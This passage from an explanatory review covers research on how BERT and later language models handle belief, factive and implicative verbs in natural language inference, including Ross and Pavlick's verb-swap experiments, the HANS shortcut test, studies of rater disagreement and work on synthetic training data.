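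Basmov and colleagues got very different answers from people than Ross and Pavlick did. For the princess pairs and others like them, the majority of raters chose "neutral" every time the premise had a non-factive verb, with no sign of a veridicality bias. Both studies recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, but Basmov and colleagues used five workers who had proved reliable in earlier tasks, and asked them for one of three labels instead of a rating on a scale. Either difference could have encouraged stricter answers. The size of the human bias, and therefore how far a model exaggerates it, seems to depend partly on how researchers ask the question.

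Two studies from 2026 tested whether models give a claim less weight when it is presented as someone's belief or as hearsay. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false claims to 18 open-weight Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and checked whether the models then accepted them. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive forms, while commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive. This fits the contrast between "believe" and "remember", although a command also differs from a report in other ways. Unlike the 2019 test, this one used claims that contradicted facts the models had already learned.

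Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model estimated the probability of a hypothesis before and after receiving new information. The estimate usually moved less when the information was introduced with "Someone said that" than when it was presented as something the model had learned. The difference was between 2 and 9 percentage points in 13 of the 15 model set-ups. These models treat "say" as weaker than a plain statement, but the study has no human figures to show how much weaker it should be. It also measured the effect on a separate hypothesis, whereas Ross and Pavlick asked about the reported claim itself.

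A story can reverse the human tendency to believe the complement. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used stories in which someone moves an object, with or without its owner seeing. Both people and the 41 open-weight models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to the owner when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the..." than when it began "John looks for the book in the...". The readers already knew where the book was. Ross and Pavlick's raters had no such information, which is probably why they took "thinks" as a reason to believe the complement.

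Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether 24 models could keep a person's beliefs separate from the facts in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025). One task gave the model a statement beginning "I believe that" and asked whether the speaker believed it. This is nearly the reverse of the 2019 task, which asked whether the complement was true. The answer is always yes, even when the belief is false, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent for true beliefs to 64.4 percent for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. According to the publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, the models tended to correct the speaker instead of acknowledging the belief. With third-person beliefs ("Mary believes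 that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also included questions with "I know".

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the "I believe" task with 18 expressions and found that the result depends heavily on the verb. The ten models tested were all open-weight, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. On average, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "believe" and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "seriously doubt". Most of the problem came from models checking whether the claim was true when the question was only whether the speaker believed it. Telling them not to check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81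 percent for "believe" and three similar expressions.

The same instruction helped less with "vaguely remember", where accuracy on false claims rose only from 33 to 62 percent. Factivity may be part of the reason, since "remember that" is on Ross and Pavlick's list of factive verbs, and on a strict reading nobody can remember that something happened if it didn't. Nguyen and Salim count "yes" as the only correct answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?", but a model that answers "no" when X is false may be treating "remember" as factive, as linguists do.

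## Swapping verbs, and the related critiques by Pavlick and her collaborators

Ross and Pavlick tested what BERT's predictions depend on, which its partial agreement with people doesn't show. The predictions might depend on "refuse" appearing anywhere in a sentence, for example, or only on the two-word string "refuse to". Ross and Pavlick altered one part of each sentence and checked how the predictions changed.

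### The three swaps

In their example, a main-verb swap replaces a sentence's main verb with "try", so "He attempted to overcome the sensation" becomes "He tried to overcome the sensation". The hypothesis is still "He overcame the sensation". A model that understood the new sentence should answer as it does for sentences that originally contained "try to".

A complement-verb swap instead puts "try" inside the complement. The premise becomes "He attempted to try the sensation" and the hypothesis becomes "He tried the sensation". Whether he tried it depends on "attempted", so the model should give the same answer as before the swap. If its answer changes to fit "try", the model does not account for the verb's position.

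The last experiment keeps the verb and swaps "to" and "that". "They tried to get his attention" becomes "They tried that get his attention", which is ungrammatical. Ross and Pavlick meant this as a control. Breaking the string "try to" should move BERT's predictions far from its usual ones for that verb if BERT reacts only to the string, and much less if it also uses the rest of the sentence.

For each verb, the target is BERT's set of predictions for sentences that originally contained it, and the baseline is its predictions for the dataset's original sentences in general. KL divergence measures how far the predictions after a swap (P) are from either of these (Q):

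KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose BERT's answers for "fail to" are 10 percent entailment, 10 percent neutral and 80 percent contradiction, and the baseline is 70, 10 and 20 percent. If swapping "fail" into other sentences gives 15, 10 and 75 percent, the result is about 0.01 from the target and 0.76 from the baseline (using natural logarithms). In this invented case, the verb keeps nearly all of its effect in the other sentences.

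The measure compares proportions of answers, so it doesn't show whether BERT was right about any particular sentence, and nobody rated the swapped sentences. The experiments therefore test whether BERT is sensitive to the verb. Moving a verb into a new sentence can reproduce BERT's mistakes with that verb as easily as its correct answers.

### How far the predictions moved

In each cell, the first number is the distance from the target and the second is the distance from the baseline.

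| Signature | Main verb, positive | Main verb, negative | Complement verb, positive | Complement verb, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.08 |
| +/− | 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.39 |
| −/+ | 0.04 / 1.32 | 0.06 / 1.40 | 1.36 / 0.04 | 1.39 / 0.42 |
| ◦/+ | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| ◦/− | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.76 | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.42 |
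| −/◦ | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 1.90 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.35 |
| +/◦ | 0.00 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.02 |
| ◦/◦ | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.02 |

After a main-verb swap, predictions should be close to the target, and in 13 of the 16 cells they are closer to it than to the baseline. The clearest case is the −/+ row, which covers "fail to" and "forget to". In positive contexts, putting one of these verbs into other sentences left BERT's predictions 0.04 from the target and 1.32 from the baseline. That target comes from only 25 sentences, but the gap is so large that the small sample matters little.

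The three exceptions are "attempt to" in positive contexts, and the +/◦ and ◦/◦ verbs under negation. In all three, the new predictions are within 0.06 of both the target and the baseline. The target and baseline were already too close for the swap to show which one the predictions followed, so these cells aren't evidence that BERT ignored the verb.

This problem affects neutral verbs most. They supply 935 of the 1,498 sentences, so the baseline consists mostly of predictions for neutral verbs and is nearly the same as their target. A model that ignored the main verb would get almost the same scores in the ◦/◦ row. The row also averages over 93 verbs, some of which are included only because of the default label. Putting "hope" only into sentences that originally had "fail" or "refuse" would have been more informative.

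In positive contexts, "refuse to" and the other −/◦ verbs moved BERT's predictions only part of the way to the target, leaving them 0.28 away. This may be because the class includes "remain to", which implies that something hasn't happened in "that remains to be seen" but means "stay" in most other sentences.

Complement-verb swaps should end near the baseline, but in 4 of 16 cells they end nearer to the target. Two of these, +/+ and ◦/+ in positive contexts, involve differences of 0.03 or less. The other two look more serious because, under negation, the swaps for "manage to" and similar verbs, and for "attempt to", end 0.01 from the target and about 0.4 from the baseline.

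However, the inserted verb probably didn't cause this. For all four signatures whose listed verbs take only "to", swapping the complement verb left BERT's predictions 0.03 or 0.04 from the baseline in positive contexts and 0.35 to 0.42 from it in negative ones. Inserting "fail" moved the predictions about as far as inserting "manage", although the two verbs have opposite implications. Something common to these sentences must have shifted the predictions, perhaps because the baseline mixes "to" and "that" sentences. The result happened to resemble BERT's usual predictions for "did not manage to". The evidence that BERT distinguishes a main verb from a verb in the complement is therefore somewhat better than the count of exceptions suggests.

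### Sentences that aren't English

Ross and Pavlick also put verbs into sentences with the wrong type of complement. For example, "I decided that the department had acted illegally" becomes "I tried that the department had acted illegally". The next table gives the distance from the target after swapping the main verb in sentences with the right complement type, doing the same with the wrong type, and exchanging "to" and "that" in the verb's own sentences.

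| Signature | Matching complement | Mismatched complement | "To" and "that" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| +/− | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| −/+ | 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.10 |
| ◦/+ | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ◦/− | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| −/◦ | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| +/◦ | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| ◦/◦ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

The first two columns fit Ross and Pavlick's conclusion that BERT treats "know that" and "know to" as different constructions. A verb had much less of its usual effect when it appeared with the wrong type of complement.

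They also concluded that exchanging "to" and "that" moves the predictions only a little, and less than a mismatched verb does. This holds for five signatures but not for ◦/+, +/◦ and ◦/◦, which together cover 1,078 of the 1,498 sentences. The comparison isn't fair for neutral verbs, whose mismatched score is low only because their target and baseline are so similar. But a shift of 0.46 is substantial regardless, so for most of the dataset BERT did depend on whether "to" or "that" followed the verb.

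It is hard to say whether that is a fault. "They tried that get his attention" has no correct answer, so any prediction would be reasonable. But some of the mismatched swaps produce good English. "I forgot that the department had acted illegally" is a normal sentence in which "forget" is factive, so BERT's predictions should be far from those for "forget to". Part of the 1.72 in the −/+ row may be BERT getting "forget that" right, and part may be BERT failing to interpret "I failed that the department had acted illegally", but the average can't separate the two.

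### HANS and the clause inside the premise

A few months earlier, Pavlick had helped to write a much harsher assessment of BERT. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were using three shortcuts, each of which accepts a hypothesis because of how it overlaps with the premise:

- **Lexical overlap:** accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words.
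- **Subsequence:** accept any unbroken string of words from the premise.
- **Constituent:** accept any complete phrase or clause in the premise.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs that support each shortcut and those that contradict it. Each shortcut's counts include those for the narrower shortcuts below it in the table. For each of the three shortcuts, they then wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Random guessing would score 0.50 on the resulting test set, HANS.

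| Shortcut | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut is right | BERT's accuracy when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

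BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test set. People recruited through Mechanical Turk averaged 76 percent on a sample of HANS. They did about equally well on items where the shortcuts give the right answer and items where they give the wrong one, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

One pair of templates overlaps directly with Ross and Pavlick's test. Given premises like "The president remembered that the actors performed", BERT correctly accepted "The actors performed" 99 percent of the time. Given premises like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", it wrongly accepted "The lawyer saw the banker" 78 percent of the time.

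The constituent shortcut would produce half of the veridicality bias, because a model using it treats every "that" clause as true, whatever the verb. Negation in MNLI could produce the other half. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could label these pairs by answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears. A model that used both shortcuts would treat every verb as +/−, which is the pattern people showed with neutral verbs. BERT could therefore have acquired its bias without learning how people interpret "think" or "want".

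But these shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because "fail" had an effect when Ross and Pavlick put it into other sentences. HANS contains weaker evidence that the verb matters, since BERT accepted clauses under verbs like "said" less often than under verbs like "remembered". The two papers are compatible if BERT accepts the clause by default and some verbs, especially those with a − in their signature, override that default.

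The papers use different standards. HANS follows the verb's signature and counts "entailment" after "said that" as an error, whereas Ross and Pavlick go by the raters' answers. Some of the answers that look like a shortcut in HANS are therefore acceptable, human-like behaviour by Ross and Pavlick's standard.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether training data could fix the problem. After they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, BERT scored 1.00 in all six parts of the test. They then repeated the training but withheld some templates, including both of those with "that" clauses. BERT correctly rejected 98 percent of the clauses under verbs like "said", but accepted only 43 percent of those under verbs like "remembered". It had become much more likely to reject clauses in general. The gap in acceptance rates between the two kinds of verb also grew, from 21 percentage points to 41, so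 BERT was relying more on the verb as well.

McCoy, Min and Linzen's (2019) follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gives a reason for caution about both papers. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Results varied mostly on the lexical-overlap items and were fairly stable on the other parts of HANS. Ross and Pavlick don't mention training BERT more than once, so their smaller differences could change with another run, though a gap like 0.04 against 1.32 probably wouldn't disappear.

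### When raters disagree

Using HANS, or averaging three ratings per pair, means assuming that each pair has one right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski questioned this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, which appeared in the same month as Ross and Pavlick's paper. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including MNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

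If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the true answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single hump and another that could have several, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs needed only one hump. But in 20 percent, a second hump held more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra humps generally improved predictions of the held-back ratings. In one of their examples, some people seemed to treat "confess that" as factive and others didn't.

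They also tested whether people disagreed because they had too little context. Raters saw two words, two sentences containing those words, or a whole paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness alone shouldn't divide people into two groups, and the evidence for separate groups was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with words.

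This is a problem for averages of three ratings. If readers divide evenly between two interpretations, three randomly chosen raters will all come from the same group a quarter of the time, and the pair will look unanimous. The rest of the time, the average will tend to fall between the groups. If a fifth of Ross and Pavlick's pairs were like this, about 600 would be affected, though this is a rough estimate because the two studies used different sentences. The general veridicality bias is less vulnerable to this problem than the ratings for individual sentences because it is averaged over many sentences.

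BERT's probabilities didn't capture the disagreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski looked only at the 289 pairs where BERT, the original label and the new majority label all agreed. The cross-entropy between BERT's probabilities and people's answers, another measure of mismatch, was still 0.37, while chance variation alone would give 0.03. They concluded that researchers should compare models with the full spread of human answers instead of reporting accuracy or a correlation with the average, both of which Ross and Pavlick report.

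### Tests of other inferences

Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) produced one of two broader collections in this group of papers. *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* converted 13 existing datasets into about 570,000 inference pairs covering seven phenomena, from puns to whether an event happened. One part uses the MegaVeridicality verbs. InferSent, a model older than BERT, scored 56 percent on that part after training on MNLI, although always choosing the more common label would have scored 67 percent. Training on the verb pairs raised its score to about 85 percent, which suggests it had learned little about these verbs from MNLI. But a model given only the hypotheses reached 78 percent, so much of the gain may not have required the verb.

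In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), Kim, Patel and colleagues, including Alexis Ross, altered small grammatical words such as "not", "the" and "without" in 3,544 examples across nine tasks. BERT averaged 69 percent and individual people averaged 83. On the negation task, BERT scored 65 percent and people scored 80. This task is relevant to Ross and Pavlick's verb test because half of that test's premises contain an added "not".

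All these papers argue that a good score on a standard test can hide what a model has or hasn't learned, and most use specially constructed sentences to find out. They disagree about what is at fault. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, Poliak and colleagues argue that MNLI covers too few kinds of inference, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object to the labels themselves. Ross and Pavlick are the most positive about BERT, partly because they accept people's biases as the standard.

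Several of the papers were collaborations between universities, and many of their authors had met at the 2018 JSALT workshop. HANS came from Johns Hopkins and Brown, while the function-word paper had authors from both, as well as from New York University, Harvard and Google. In Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), Pavlick recalled that she and Ian Tenney of Google worked on evaluating the sentence representations the team built.

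### Synthetic data and the same shortcuts

HANS has remained useful for testing small models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models labeled 94.7 percent of HANS pairs "entailment", when the correct share is 50 percent. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, scored 52.3 percent on HANS before the researchers adjusted its internal activations.

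In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) used HANS to study a newer concern about training language models on text written by other models, which developers increasingly do. If the model writing the text relies on a shortcut, its examples might contain more cases where the shortcut works, and a model trained on them might rely on it even more.

They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, to label MNLI pairs and another to write new ones. They then took six versions of the labelling model, trained on anywhere from none to nearly all of MNLI, and trained each further on up to 73,080 of the synthetic pairs. For comparison, they did the same with real MNLI pairs and with a deliberately biased synthetic set in which lexical overlap always meant entailment.

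They expected scores to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. Only the version that had started with 20,000 MNLI examples clearly showed this pattern. The version trained on nearly all of MNLI also got worse on HANS, but its scores did not fall steadily as synthetic data increased. Real data usually helped more on HANS, or did less harm, but the difference was smaller than they had expected. As predicted, the biased set lowered accuracy towards zero on the HANS items where lexical overlap is misleading.

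Their counts suggest that the ordinary synthetic data did so little damage because it repeated MNLI's bias without making it much stronger. Full lexical overlap was more common in the synthetic pairs than in MNLI under all three labels. Among pairs with full overlap, about 92 percent of the synthetic ones were labelled entailment, compared with 90 percent in MNLI. Zhang and Pavlick caution that other biases, and other ways of mixing real and synthetic data, could behave differently.
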